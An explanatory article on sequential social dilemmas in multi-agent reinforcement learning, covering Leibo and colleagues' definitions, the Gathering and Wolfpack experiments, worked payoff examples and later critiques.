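# Sequential social dilemmas: cooperation problems that unfold over time

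## From matrix games to games that unfold over time

A sequential social dilemma is a game of many steps in which each player is tempted to act in ways that hurt the group. The players share an environment that their actions change, and cooperating or defecting is a pattern of behavior over many steps rather than a single move. Leibo, Zambaldi and three colleagues at DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, named and formally defined the idea in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). They wanted to keep the conflict of interest found in the Prisoner's Dilemma while dropping the assumption that a player cooperates or defects through one choice.

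For example, two neighbours might draw on the same well. Each would like more water, but if both take a lot, the level falls and both go short. If one of them carries home two buckets instead of one, day after day, the other eventually has reason to complain, even though there was no particular moment at which the first defected.

### The dilemma as a table

Psychologists had studied such situations for decades. In their review, *The psychology of social dilemmas* (2013), Van Lange, Joireman and colleagues credit Dawes with one of the first formal definitions, from 1980. Dawes defined a social dilemma as a situation in which each person does best by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off if nobody cooperates than if everyone does. Van Lange and colleagues think this is too narrow. Their definition requires only that not cooperating be tempting at times. They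 add that the individual often gains immediately while the loss to the group builds up slowly, as when a fleet overharvests a shared fishing ground.

The simplest formal model is a matrix game, in which each player picks one action once and a table gives the payoffs. Suppose each neighbour decides, without knowing the other's decision, whether to draw sparingly (cooperate) or heavily (defect). The payoffs to the neighbour who picks the row are then:

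| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R | S |
| **Defect** | T | P |

R is the reward for mutual cooperation and P the punishment for mutual defection. S is the "sucker" payoff for cooperating with a defector, and T the temptation payoff for defecting on a cooperator. Leibo and colleagues count a matrix game as a social dilemma when the four numbers satisfy four conditions:

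1. R > P: both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
2. R > S: a player prefers mutual cooperation to being the sucker.
3. 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation beats an even chance of exploiting and being exploited.
4. T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both.

The third condition is the least obvious. Suppose R = 3, S = 0 and T = 7, which violates it. Two players who took turns exploiting each other would each average 3.5 a round, more than the 3 they would get from steady cooperation, so cooperating would no longer be the best thing they could do together.

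Greed and fear are the two motives to defect. The words refer to differences between payoffs and carry no claim about anyone's feelings, a point that *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* makes explicitly. Three well-known games show the possible combinations, here with the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues use:

| Game | R | P | S | T | Motive to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | greed and fear |
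| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | greed |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | fear |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. In Chicken, a player does best by defecting against a cooperator but cooperating with a defector, which scores 1 rather than 0. The game has two equilibria in which players do not randomise, and in each of them one player cooperates and the other defects. In the Stag Hunt, a player who expects the other to cooperate should cooperate too, because that scores 4 and defecting scores 3. With these payoffs, a player who thinks the other is less than 50% likely to cooperate does better to defect.

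Dawes's definition fits only the Prisoner's Dilemma, because neither of the other games has an option that is best whatever the other player does. The "or" in the fourth condition means that all three games qualify. Researchers have not agreed on which games should count, and their disagreement is substantive. Raub, Buskens and Corten (2014), in *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation*, note that when a game has several equilibria, whether it is a dilemma depends on which one rational players would reach. If hunters can count on reaching the better equilibrium, the Stag Hunt poses no problem.

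### What the table leaves out

Leibo and colleagues list five features of real dilemmas that a matrix game lacks, and the well has all of them. First, the dilemma extends over time. Heavy use does little harm in a day but a great deal over a summer. Second, "cooperate" and "defect" are labels for policies, or rules of conduct, since an extra bucket on washing day may mean nothing by itself. Third, cooperation comes in degrees. Fourth, the neighbours choose only partly at the same time, because each can notice what the other is starting to do and adjust. Fifth, both act on partial information. Neither knows how much water the ground holds or how much the other took after dark.

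Game theorists already knew some of this. Raub and colleagues describe a Public Goods Game in which each player contributes any amount up to a fixed endowment, so cooperation is a matter of degree, and a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves after seeing the other's choice. Theorists could also add time by having the same two players repeat a matrix game. The complaint therefore applies more to the two-by-two game than to game theory at large. But in a repeated matrix game the players face the same payoff table every round, whereas neighbours who take too much water from a well on Monday find less in it on Tuesday.

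### Markov games

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, described games in which the players' choices affect what situation they face next. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call Shapley's model the first general dynamic model of a game. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, brought the model into artificial intelligence under its other name, Markov games. He treated only two players with exactly opposed goals, and noted that this simplification made it impossible to consider cooperation. Leibo and colleagues needed the general version, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

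A Markov game has these parts, with a small version of the well to illustrate them:

- **States**: the situations the players can be in. The water stands at full, half or quarter level.
- **Observations**: what each player can perceive of the state. A neighbour looks over the edge, and may or may not make out the level.
- **Actions**: what each player can do at each step. Each neighbour dips a bucket once or twice a day.
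- **Transitions**: a rule, possibly involving chance, that gives the next state from the present state and everyone's actions. Overnight the well recovers to full if the neighbours dipped twice between them, to half if they dipped three times, and to a quarter if they dipped four times.
- **Rewards**: what each player gets at each step. A dip brings up a whole bucket from a full well, half a bucket at half level and a quarter at quarter level.

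A policy maps what a player observes to a choice of action, which may be random. "Always dip once" and "dip once if the well is full, otherwise twice" are both policies. Littman's wording allows a policy to depend on everything that has happened so far, while Leibo and colleagues let it depend only on the current observation. This restricts policies less than it seems to, because the state can carry traces of the past. For example, a neighbour who dipped once yesterday and finds the well half full this morning knows how many times the other neighbour dipped.

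The players care about their return, the sum of their rewards over time. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is today's reward, r₁ tomorrow's, and so on. When policies or transitions involve chance, the quantity of interest is the average of this sum over the possible courses of play. A higher γ gives more weight to the future. Littman offers a reading of it that suits the well: γ is the probability that the game goes on after the current move. If there is a one in ten chance each night that the town connects both houses to the mains, and the well stops mattering, then γ is 0.9.

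A matrix game is a stochastic game with a single state. For the game to be strictly one-shot, the discount factor γ must also be zero (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2022, *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*). With one state and a positive γ, the players play the same matrix game repeatedly.

Nash equilibrium is defined as before, with policies in place of actions and returns in place of payoffs, but an equilibrium can be hard to compute. Deng and colleagues study equilibria in which each player's behaviour depends only on the current state and no player can gain by changing policy, whatever state play starts from. They prove that computing even an approximate equilibrium of this kind is PPAD-complete, which means that a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

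Leibo and colleagues instead let agents learn by trial and error and observed the behaviour that resulted. Their agents are independent learners, meaning that each one learns from its own reward and treats the other as part of the environment. A neighbour who learns this way tries two dips for a while, notes how much water comes up, and adjusts. If the other neighbour changes habits, the well seems to have changed. Littman had warned that training two learners together in this way has no mathematical justification and that both can get stuck early. Leibo and colleagues accept this limitation and describe it as a kind of bounded rationality, since the agents don't reason about one another's learning. They wanted to know what social effects follow from a given way of learning, rather than what a perfectly rational player ought to do, so a shifting environment is part of what they want to model.

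### Back to a table

The definition of a sequential social dilemma reduces a Markov game to four numbers, as in a matrix game. For a given starting state, one policy counts as cooperating and another as defecting, and R, P, S and T are the long-run returns when the two players follow those policies.

In the well example, suppose cooperating means always dipping once and defecting means always dipping twice, the well is full on the first day, and γ = 0.9. If both neighbours cooperate, the well stays full and each gets a bucket a day, for a return of 10. If only one defects, the defector gets two buckets on the first day and two half-buckets on every later day, for a return of 2 + 9 = 11, while the cooperator gets one bucket and then one half-bucket a day, for 1 + 4.5 = 5.5. If both defect, each gets two buckets on the first day and half a bucket a day after that, for 2 + 4.5 = 6.5.

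| | Other always dips once | Other always dips twice |
|---|---|---|
| **Always dip once** | R = 10 | S = 5.5 |
| **Always dip twice** | T = 11 | P = 6.5 |

All four conditions hold, and both greed and fear are present, so the table is a Prisoner's Dilemma. It would not be one if the neighbours expected the mains soon enough. Greed and fear are each worth one bucket at any discount factor γ, but R exceeds P only when γ is above two thirds. At γ = 0.5, R is 2 and P is 2.5, so there is no dilemma because both neighbours do better by draining the well together.

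The practice of summarising long strategies in a small payoff table came from empirical game-theoretic analysis, a method for games too complicated to write down and solve. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, trace the method to work around 2000 on supply chains, pricing and bidding, in which researchers simulated a few trading strategies against each other and looked for equilibria in the resulting table. Leibo and colleagues borrow the term "empirical payoff matrix" from this literature. When the returns can't be calculated by hand, they estimate them by having policies play each other repeatedly and averaging the results.

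Wellman and colleagues stress that such a table is a model of the game and usually covers only some of the strategies that players could use. In the table for the well, mutual heavy drawing is an equilibrium, because switching to one dip against a neighbour who always dips twice lowers the return from 6.5 to 5.5. But the well also allows policies that the table leaves out. For example, a neighbour can dip twice on the first day, then once whenever the water is at quarter level and twice whenever it is back at half. Against a partner who always dips twice, this earns about 7.4, so the pair of policies that is an equilibrium of the table is not an equilibrium of the Markov game.

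Leibo and colleagues define a sequential social dilemma as a triple (M, Πᶜ, Πᴰ). M is a Markov game, Πᶜ is a set of policies that count as cooperation, and Πᴰ is a set of policies that count as defection, with no policy in both. The game is a sequential social dilemma when, from some starting states, a cooperating policy and a defecting policy produce values of R, P, S and T that satisfy the four conditions. This definition is for two interchangeable players, meaning that each gets the same return in the same position. For larger groups, researchers instead plot payoffs against the number of cooperators.

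Whether a Markov game is a Prisoner's Dilemma depends on which policies count as cooperation and defection, so the claim is incomplete without naming them. Suppose cooperation means the wary policy from before, which dips once if the well is full and twice otherwise. Two wary neighbours still get 10 each, because the well never falls. But someone who always dips twice beside a wary neighbour now gets only 6.95, and the wary one gets 5.95. Greed has disappeared (6.95 is less than 10) while fear remains (6.5 is more than 5.95). The table has become a Stag Hunt, although the well, the water and the discount factor have not changed.

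### Who counts as a cooperator

The actions in a matrix game are already labelled as cooperation or defection, but in a Markov game someone has to label the policies, and even modest environments allow an enormous number of them. Leibo and colleagues choose a behavioural measure of how cooperative or uncooperative a policy is, such as its aggressiveness, α(π) for a policy π, and set two cut-offs. Policies with α below the lower cut-off go into the cooperative set, Πᶜ, and policies with α above the upper one go into the defecting set, Πᴰ.

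They say they are "forced" to label policies by measuring conduct because cooperativeness in sequential behaviour is usually a matter of degree. A learned policy is rarely at either extreme, and no single action shows whether it is cooperative. Measuring conduct also keeps the labels separate from the payoffs, so the four conditions can fail. If researchers instead called a policy cooperative because it led to good joint returns, the condition R > P would be true more or less by construction.

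At the well, the obvious measure is the average number of dips per day. Say that a neighbour who averages below 1.2 is a cooperator and one who averages above 1.8 is a defector. Someone who tosses a coin every morning to choose between one dip and two averages 1.5 and is neither, and the same is true of the neighbour who alternates between them and did well against a heavy drawer. Leibo and colleagues state that the two sets need not cover all policies. Leaving a gap keeps borderline conduct from blurring the contrast between R, P, S and T, but the resulting table doesn't describe the policies in between.

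Choosing the measure and cut-offs still requires a judgement about what cooperation looks like in a particular game, and later researchers have disputed how to make it. The wary neighbour is hard to classify because her behaviour depends on who lives beside her. She dips once a day for as long as the well lasts if her neighbour is sparing. If her neighbour dips heavily, she dips once on the first day and twice on every day after, an average of 1.9 over ten days. She can therefore count as a cooperator in one case and a defector in the other, even though she follows the same rule in both.

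## Gathering: scarcity and aggression

Gathering is the first game that Leibo and colleagues analysed with their definition. Two players collect apples on a small gridded map, and each can fire a beam at the other. The researchers count a player who fires often as a defector and one who leaves the other alone as a cooperator.

### The rules

A player who collects an apple gets 1 point, and the apple grows back in the same place after a fixed number of steps. The beam travels straight ahead of the player, and a player hit twice leaves the map for a fixed number of steps before returning. Neither player gains or loses points from this, so the only reason to shoot is to have the apples to oneself for a while. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

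At every step, both players choose among eight actions: moving one square in any of four directions, turning left or right, firing, and standing still. Each player sees only 15 squares ahead and ten to either side, so it can lose sight of a rival behind it.

Leibo and colleagues varied how long an apple takes to grow back, which makes apples plentiful or scarce, and how long a player who has been hit twice stays off the map. They call the second setting "conflict-cost", which describes only its effect on the victim. While the victim is away, the shooter has the apples to itself, so a longer removal increases both the victim's loss and the shooter's gain.

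### What the agents learned

Each player was an independent learner with its own deep Q-network, a neural network that takes in the player's view of the map and puts out one number for each action. The number is an estimate of the return that will follow if the player takes that action now. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate and sometimes picks at random, so that it goes on trying things. After each step, training moves the estimate for the action just taken towards

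r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward the agent received, s′ is what it sees next, and max Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action a′ available there. The discount factor γ was 0.99 by default.

This rule lets an agent learn to shoot even though shooting scores no points. With the other player gone, the agent collects apples faster, so its estimates for those situations rise. The second term passes some of that value back to the shot that removed the rival, then to the first hit, then to the turn that lined it up. Agents with higher discount factors shot more readily, probably because the reward for shooting arrives late. At γ = 0.99, an apple 20 steps away still counts for 0.82 of an apple now.

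Leibo and colleagues trained the agents for 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. They measured aggression as the number of times an agent fired its beam divided by the number of steps in which both players were on the map. An agent that fires 30 times in an episode, with both players present for 600 steps, has a beam-use rate of 0.05. Without the division, an effective shooter could look peaceful because it would spend much of the episode with nobody to shoot at.

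The agents became highly aggressive where apples were scarce or removal lasted a long time, and less aggressive where apples were plentiful or removal was short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When beam use changed later, it almost always increased.

It is less clear what kind of decision maker these agents model. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), a post for general readers, describes the agents as learning to behave rationally and compares them to *homo economicus*, the perfectly self-interested decision maker of economics. The technical paper claims to model only whatever part of cooperation comes from habit. This narrower claim fits the experiment better, since the agents did not reason about each other and nobody checked whether their policies were best replies.

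### Why plenty brings peace

A rough calculation with made-up numbers shows how the two settings work together. Suppose the map has ten apples, a player can pick up at most one every two steps, and lining up and landing two hits takes eight steps.

If apples grow back in five steps, the map can supply two apples a step, twice as many as both players together can pick. Each player gets an apple every two steps whether or not the other is there. A player that spends eight steps aiming at the other misses four apples and gains none in return.

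If apples instead take 40 steps to grow back, the map supplies one apple every four steps. Two players who each work half the map get one apple every eight steps, while a player alone gets one every four. A player now gives up only one apple to aim, and gains two and a half by removing the rival for 20 steps. If removal lasts five steps, the player gains only about 0.6 of an apple, which is less than the apple given up to aim.

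Leibo and colleagues give the same explanation for why agents were peaceful when apples were plentiful. When apples grew back very fast, a single agent could not collect them quickly enough to keep up, so it had nothing to gain from being alone, however much it valued future rewards.

In the calculation, scarcity affects whether shooting is worthwhile only until apples are scarce enough for one player to collect them all. Beyond that point, slower regrowth reduces the apples a player loses while aiming and the apples it gains by removing the other player in the same proportion, so only the length of the removal matters.

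### Estimating the payoff table

A high rate of shooting doesn't make a game a social dilemma. The four conditions are about returns, which Leibo and colleagues estimated in five steps:

1. They trained some agents where apples were plentiful and removal short, and others where apples were scarce and removal long.
2. They labelled the policies by origin. Policies from the plentiful settings went into the cooperative set, Πᶜ, and policies from the scarce settings into the defecting set, Πᴰ.
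3. They picked a combination of respawn time and removal time to examine.
4. For each player they drew one cooperating and one defecting policy at random. They matched these policies against each other for an episode and entered the returns in the corresponding cells of the table.
5. They repeated the draw until the averages in the cells settled, then moved on to the next combination of settings.

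Each combination of settings has its own empirical payoff matrix, all based on the same two pools of policies. Leibo and colleagues sorted the matrices by greed (T − R) and fear (P − S). Some were not dilemmas, either because mutual cooperation did not beat mutual defection or because there was neither greed nor fear. Most of the others were Prisoner's Dilemmas.

Greed leads players to shoot because a player who removes a peaceful rival gets all the apples. Fear does too, because a player who never shoots back never gets time alone with the apples. When both players shoot, both lose time aiming and being off the map, but Leibo and colleagues point out that they typically take turns tagging each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples.

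The made-up numbers from before, with apples that take 40 steps to grow back and removal that lasts 20, show the same pattern. Whenever somebody shoots, play runs in cycles of 28 steps, eight for aiming and 20 for the removal. A shooter facing a peaceful player collects five apples per cycle, all of them while alone. The peaceful player collects one, from its own half of the map, before the second hit lands. If both shoot, neither collects anything while aiming, and each wins half of the duels, for an average of two and a half apples per cycle. Over 1,000 steps this comes to roughly:

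| | Other collects peacefully | Other shoots |
|---|---|---|
| **Collect peacefully** | R = 125 | S = 36 |
| **Shoot** | T = 179 | P = 89 |

All four conditions hold, with both greed and fear, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Shortening the removal to five steps gives R = 125, T = 96, S = 77 and P = 48, which is no longer a social dilemma.

The fear depends on shooters taking turns, and a small rule change can stop them from doing so. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) describes such a case. The team started from HumanCompatibleAI's *multi-agent*, an open-source environment in the style of Gathering, in which two agents could remove each other in the same step. Agents trained there ended up in what the team calls a "stun lock", repeatedly knocking each other out so that neither could collect anything. The team treated this as an error and changed the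 rule.

With such a lock, P is zero. Since no player can collect fewer than zero apples, P cannot be greater than S, and there is no fear. In the table above, replacing 89 with 0 turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into Chicken, where a player does best to stay peaceful against a determined shooter. The kind of dilemma in Gathering therefore depends partly on how the software settles simultaneous shots, even when the apples and the length of removal stay the same.

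### Problems with the estimate

The formal definition classifies policies by applying cut-offs to a measure of their aggressiveness. In the experiment, Leibo and colleagues instead classified policies by the environment in which they were trained. This is a reasonable substitute for measuring aggressiveness, because beam use differed between the environments, but agents trained in different environments also differ in other ways.

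An agent trained where apples are scarce has practiced finding food when there is little of it. It has also trained with a rival that shoots, so it has had the chance to learn to dodge. These agents do learn to dodge. Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained on a larger store of past experience defected less, which they explain by saying that the extra experience helps evasion more than aim. An agent trained where apples are plentiful has had much less opportunity to learn either skill.

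When a defector and a cooperator meet in a scarce setting, some of the defector's high return may come from better foraging, and some of the cooperator's low return may come from not knowing how to get out of the way. A peaceful agent that had learned to dodge would presumably earn more than the estimated S, and the fear would be smaller. Repeating the matches until the averages settle removes noise but does not correct this bias.

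The agents also meet as strangers. The procedure draws policies from a pool, so the two players in a match need not have learned together. How much this matters depends on what they have to do, judging by an experiment in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). There, researchers trained pairs of independent learners several times under identical conditions apart from the random seed, then swapped partners between runs. They used two games relevant to Gathering:

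- In laser tag, agents score by hitting each other with a beam. Agents with unfamiliar partners lost 34% of their reward on the smallest map and 72% on the largest of the three.
- In a version of Gathering without tagging, agents with unfamiliar partners lost 0.3%. The paper suggests that this is because the agents had no need to coordinate.

The full Gathering game combines apple picking with beam fights. The swap experiment suggests that the estimate of R is fairly reliable, because peaceful foragers can mostly ignore each other. The other three payoffs depend on how well agents aim and dodge against opponents they did not train with, so those estimates could be quite inaccurate. For example, P comes from matches between two aggressive agents that did not train together, and a pair that had fought each other for 40 million steps might score higher or lower.

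Beam use is also an imperfect measure of aggression because it counts attempts rather than harm. An agent that fires 40 times and always misses has a higher rate than one that fires four times, hits each time and removes its rival twice. The rate also doesn't distinguish starting a fight from returning fire. Some shots are accidental. At the end of training, agents still chose a random action in one step out of ten, and firing is one of the eight actions, so an agent that never otherwise fired would still fire about 12 times in 1,000 steps.

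Leibo and colleagues' point that cooperativeness is a matter of degree fairly answers the complaint that the boundary is arbitrary. They took their two sets of policies from opposite ends of the range, so moving the cut-off a little would hardly change which policies fall into each set. But agents from the two ends also had the most different training, so the difference in skills remains a problem. It is also still unclear whether another choice of cooperating and defecting policies would give another kind of game, as it did at the well.

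### Later versions of the game

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) used Gathering in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* as they tried to build an agent that cooperates with cooperative opponents without letting defectors exploit it. They needed opponents with every degree of cooperativeness. They considered producing them by changing the game's settings, as in the 2017 experiment, but objected that this requires access to the underlying software and a thorough understanding of the environment beforehand.

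They changed the agents' rewards instead, and kept one version of the game, in which apples grow back after 40 steps and removal lasts 20. A defector learned from its own apples alone. A cooperator learned from its own apples plus half a point for every apple the other player collected. Wang and colleagues then blended the two policies. With a weight w between 0 and 1, the blended policy is

w × (cooperating policy) + (1 − w) × (defecting policy)

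so that at w = 0.3 the agent draws its action from the cooperating policy 30% of the time. They caution that w only ranks policies, and that a policy with w = 0.6 isn't twice as cooperative as one with w = 0.3.

When Wang and colleagues matched the blends against each other, the two players' combined earnings rose as both became more cooperative. But with any fixed partner, a player earned more by becoming less cooperative. The researchers conclude that the game is a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, which in their definition requires both greed and fear.

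This supports the 2017 result and avoids its most awkward feature, because cooperators and defectors learned in the same environment with the same supply of apples. The labels have a different weakness, which is that the cooperators were trained to care about the other player's apples. Two of them should therefore do well together, so R > P is nearly built in. The finding adds evidence of greed and fear, which the training did not build in.

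Work by Wang and colleagues also gives some support to beam use as a measure. They trained a network to recognise how cooperative an opponent is from the course of play, and they say that in Gathering the main clue is how often the opponent fires. The training labels came from the reward weights, not from beam use. An agent that used this network to match and slightly exceed its opponent's cooperativeness reached full cooperation with a copy of itself, even when both started as defectors.

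The experiment does not test the link between scarcity and aggression, since Wang and colleagues kept the respawn and removal times fixed. Other results can be misleading because the name "Gathering" now covers more than one game. In *Learning to play against any mixture of opponents*, apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, as they also do in the variant with the stun lock, so players in both can ruin the supply by picking too much. In the 2017 game, an apple comes back after the same delay however much the players pick, and players can hurt each other only by shooting or by taking apples the other wanted.

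Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, returned to fixed respawn times with ten players on a larger map of about 120 apples. Apples and removed players both return after 25 steps. All ten players followed a single program written by a large language model, rather than learning by trial and error. The model revised the program three times, using feedback on how well it did. In one condition the feedback was only the average reward per player, and in the other it also covered four measures of how the group fared, including equality and peace.

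Gallego examined programs from representative runs. With the extra measures, the model wrote a program that gave each player the part of the map it could reach first, and no player ever fired. With reward alone, the model also divided up the map, but it added routines for finishing off wounded opponents, chasing them and firing at anyone who came close. Gallego argues that this fighting wasted actions. If so, it reduced the average harvest only slightly. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the programs, players collected 4.59 apples a step with the extra measures and 4.58 without them. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote them, the figures were 3.53 and 3.47.

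All ten players ran the same program and the model's task was to raise their average reward, so a player that gained apples by removing another was depriving a copy of itself. The temptation payoff T therefore had no role in the task, and the combat routines are not evidence of temptation. The model may have written combat code partly because the instructions in both conditions offered ready-made functions for finding opponents and aiming at them.

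Gallego's peace score is the average number of players on the map, so it falls only when players are removed, whereas beam use counts every shot, including misses. Neither measure shows how well peaceful players work together. Gallego also tested a simple program that sends each player to the nearest apple and never fires. It is perfectly peaceful by both measures, but it collected 1.29 apples a step. With 120 apples that each take 25 steps to grow back, the map can supply at most about 4.8 apples a step, and the best programs came close to that.

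## Wolfpack: the same payoff matrix, a different problem

In Wolfpack, the second game that Leibo and colleagues analysed, two wolves chase a prey and can hunt it alone or together. With some settings, the game's payoff matrix is a Prisoner's Dilemma, as it usually is in Gathering. But larger neural networks made agents fight more in Gathering and cooperate more in Wolfpack.

### The hunt

When either wolf touches the prey, the prey is captured, and every wolf within a set distance of it, called the capture radius, earns a reward. A wolf that makes the capture alone earns r_lone. If both wolves are inside the radius, each earns a larger reward, r_team, regardless of which one touched the prey. The larger reward is meant to reflect that scavengers can steal a carcass more easily from one wolf than from two.

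Leibo and colleagues varied the capture radius and the group bonus, r_team/r_lone. They measured cooperation as the average number of wolves inside the radius at each capture, and defection as two minus that average, which is the lone-wolf capture rate. If both wolves are present at seven captures out of ten, the average is 1.7 and the lone-wolf capture rate is 0.3. After training, a larger bonus and a larger radius were each associated with more wolves per capture.

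The effect of the radius is harder to interpret than that of the bonus, because the bonus changes only what the wolves earn, while the radius also changes what counts as hunting together. The radius defines a diamond of squares around the prey, which covers 25 squares at a radius of three and 85 at a radius of six. On an open map of 400 squares, a wolf wandering at random would be inside the smaller diamond about 6% of the time and inside the larger one about 21% of the time. Some of the extra cooperation measured at a large radius may therefore be coincidence.

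The wolves learned two ways to cooperate. In one, they found each other first and then hunted together. In the other, a wolf found the prey and waited nearby for its partner before making the capture. Both end with two wolves at the capture, but they may not combine well, since a wolf that waits by the prey doesn't help a partner that tries to meet somewhere else first.

This matters for the payoff matrix, which again comes from matches between policies that may not have trained together. Unfamiliar partners hardly affected apple collecting, but they can make a hunt fail. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) describes a similar game, Tag, in which two chasers must coordinate to catch a runner. Independent learners did well with their training partners and much worse with others, partly because each pair had developed its own conventions. The estimate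 of R in Wolfpack may be too low for the same reason.

A shared reward does not cause this problem by itself. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* includes a game in which two agents each earn a point once both have reached their destinations. Agents paired with unfamiliar partners lost only about 2% of their reward in this game, since each could walk to its own destination.

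### Three dilemmas in one game

As in Gathering, Leibo and colleagues labelled policies by the settings they were trained in. Policies trained with a large radius and bonus counted as cooperative, and those trained with a small radius and bonus counted as defecting. The resulting matrices included Prisoner's Dilemmas, Chicken and Stag Hunts.

A made-up example shows how the settings can produce all three. Suppose a new prey appears after every capture and a lone capture gives a reward of 1. Two pack hunters need 50 steps per capture, because they take time to gather, so they make 20 captures in an episode of 1,000 steps. Two lone wolves make 40 captures, 20 each, and are never close enough to share one. If a lone wolf is matched with a pack hunter, the lone wolf makes all 25 captures, and the pack hunter trails after it and is sometimes inside the radius.

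| Team reward | Captures the pack hunter shares | R | S | T | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 10 of 25 | 28 | 14 | 29 | 20 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 1.4 | 15 of 25 | 28 | 21 | 31 | 20 | Chicken |
| 1.8 | 10 of 25 | 36 | 18 | 33 | 20 | Stag Hunt |

A higher team reward removes greed in this example. Two pack hunters collect it at every capture, while a lone wolf collects it only when the other wolf is nearby, so R rises faster than T. A larger radius removes fear because the pack hunter arrives in time for more of the lone wolf's captures, which raises S above P.

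### Three changes to the agents

Leibo and colleagues also kept the games as they were and changed the agents:

| Change to the agents | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | rose | rose |
| Larger store of experience | fell | fell |
| Larger network | rose | fell |

Leibo and colleagues attribute the effect of network size to how hard each policy is to learn. A larger network makes the harder policy easier to learn, and that policy is defection in Gathering but cooperation in Wolfpack. In Gathering, shooting a rival requires aiming at a moving target, whereas collecting apples hardly depends on the rival. In Wolfpack, a lone hunter needs to follow only the prey, while a pack hunter must also take account of its partner. In their post for general readers, they add that the larger network was more aggressive in Gathering however scarce the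 apples were.

Hunting together may not itself require a large network. In *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) trained independent deep Q-learners to catch a faster prey. One predator learned to chase while another blocked the escape route. This division of labour appeared when all predators shared the reward and a lone predator rarely succeeded. The networks were small, with two layers of 64 units followed by two branches of 32 units each. A few hand-written rules based on distances produced similar behaviour.

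Those predators received positions and velocities as numbers. The wolves in the 2017 experiment received an image, and by default their networks had only two layers of 32 units to locate the prey and the partner and choose an action. The larger network may have helped the wolves mainly to see their partner. If so, pack hunting would still be harder than hunting alone, but as much because of perception as because of coordination.

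The prey's skill also matters, because wolves that can't easily catch the prey alone have less reason to defect. That skill varies between games called Wolfpack. In *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (2020), which uses the game to test teamwork with unfamiliar partners, the prey also learned, and lost a point whenever a wolf caught them.

Each agent learns from a store of its recent steps of play. Leibo and colleagues compared stores of 100,000 and one million steps, or the last 100 and the last 1,000 episodes. They suggest that the extra experience helps wolves coordinate, just as it helps players dodge in Gathering.

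But a larger store also holds older experience. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when several agents learn at once, old records describe opponents that no longer behave that way. They mention the short stores of the 2017 experiment as a way to avoid this problem. An agent with the million-step store learns partly from its partner's earlier, clumsier play, which could also change how often it defects. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

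A higher discount factor favours shooting in Gathering because the apples come later. Leibo and colleagues do not give a corresponding reason for Wolfpack, where patience ought to favour cooperation. Suppose a wolf next to the prey can take 1 point now or wait 20 steps for its partner and get 1.8. At γ = 0.99 the delayed reward is worth 1.47, so waiting is better, but at γ = 0.96 it is worth only 0.80. Waiting also delays later hunts, which makes it less attractive at either discount factor, but a more patient wolf still has more reason to wait.

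Patience also helps cooperation in most equilibrium theory and in some learning experiments. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2026), learners on a grid played a matrix game with their neighbours, and cooperation was negligible when γ was 0.7 or lower. Incentives therefore don't easily explain why patient wolves hunt alone more often. The cause may be the learning process, though nobody appears to have tested this. A higher γ makes an agent's estimates depend on events further in the future, which are harder to predict while the other wolf is still learning.

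### Can a payoff matrix predict the difference?

Leibo and colleagues argue that matrix models can't show the effect of network size. Both games contain Prisoner's Dilemmas, so someone who saw only the matrices would expect a larger network to have the same effect in each. They also claim that adjusting the values of R, P, S and T can't capture the difference in difficulty.

Network size can matter in a matrix game too, so an effect of size is not enough to make their case. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) had 900 agents on a grid repeatedly play a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours. Agents cooperated or defected by picking one of two actions, without having to aim or meet up. Larger networks and larger stores of experience still led to more cooperation, as long as the agents did not explore much. The comparison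 is loose because all 900 agents shared one network, while the 2017 agents learned independently.

These agents did have something to learn, because they could see and respond to their neighbours' last moves. McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, found that cooperative dilemmas can also select for greater cognitive ability in players controlled by neural networks. In a repeated matrix game, it can be hard to decide when to cooperate, even if the act of cooperating is easy.

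The stronger evidence is that the effect of network size reversed between the two games. But Leibo and colleagues compared the games over a range of settings and did not match versions of Gathering and Wolfpack with the same four payoffs. Since some versions of Wolfpack are Stag Hunts, a defender of matrix models could argue that different payoffs caused the reversal. A cleaner test would use a version of each game with nearly identical Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs and vary only network size.

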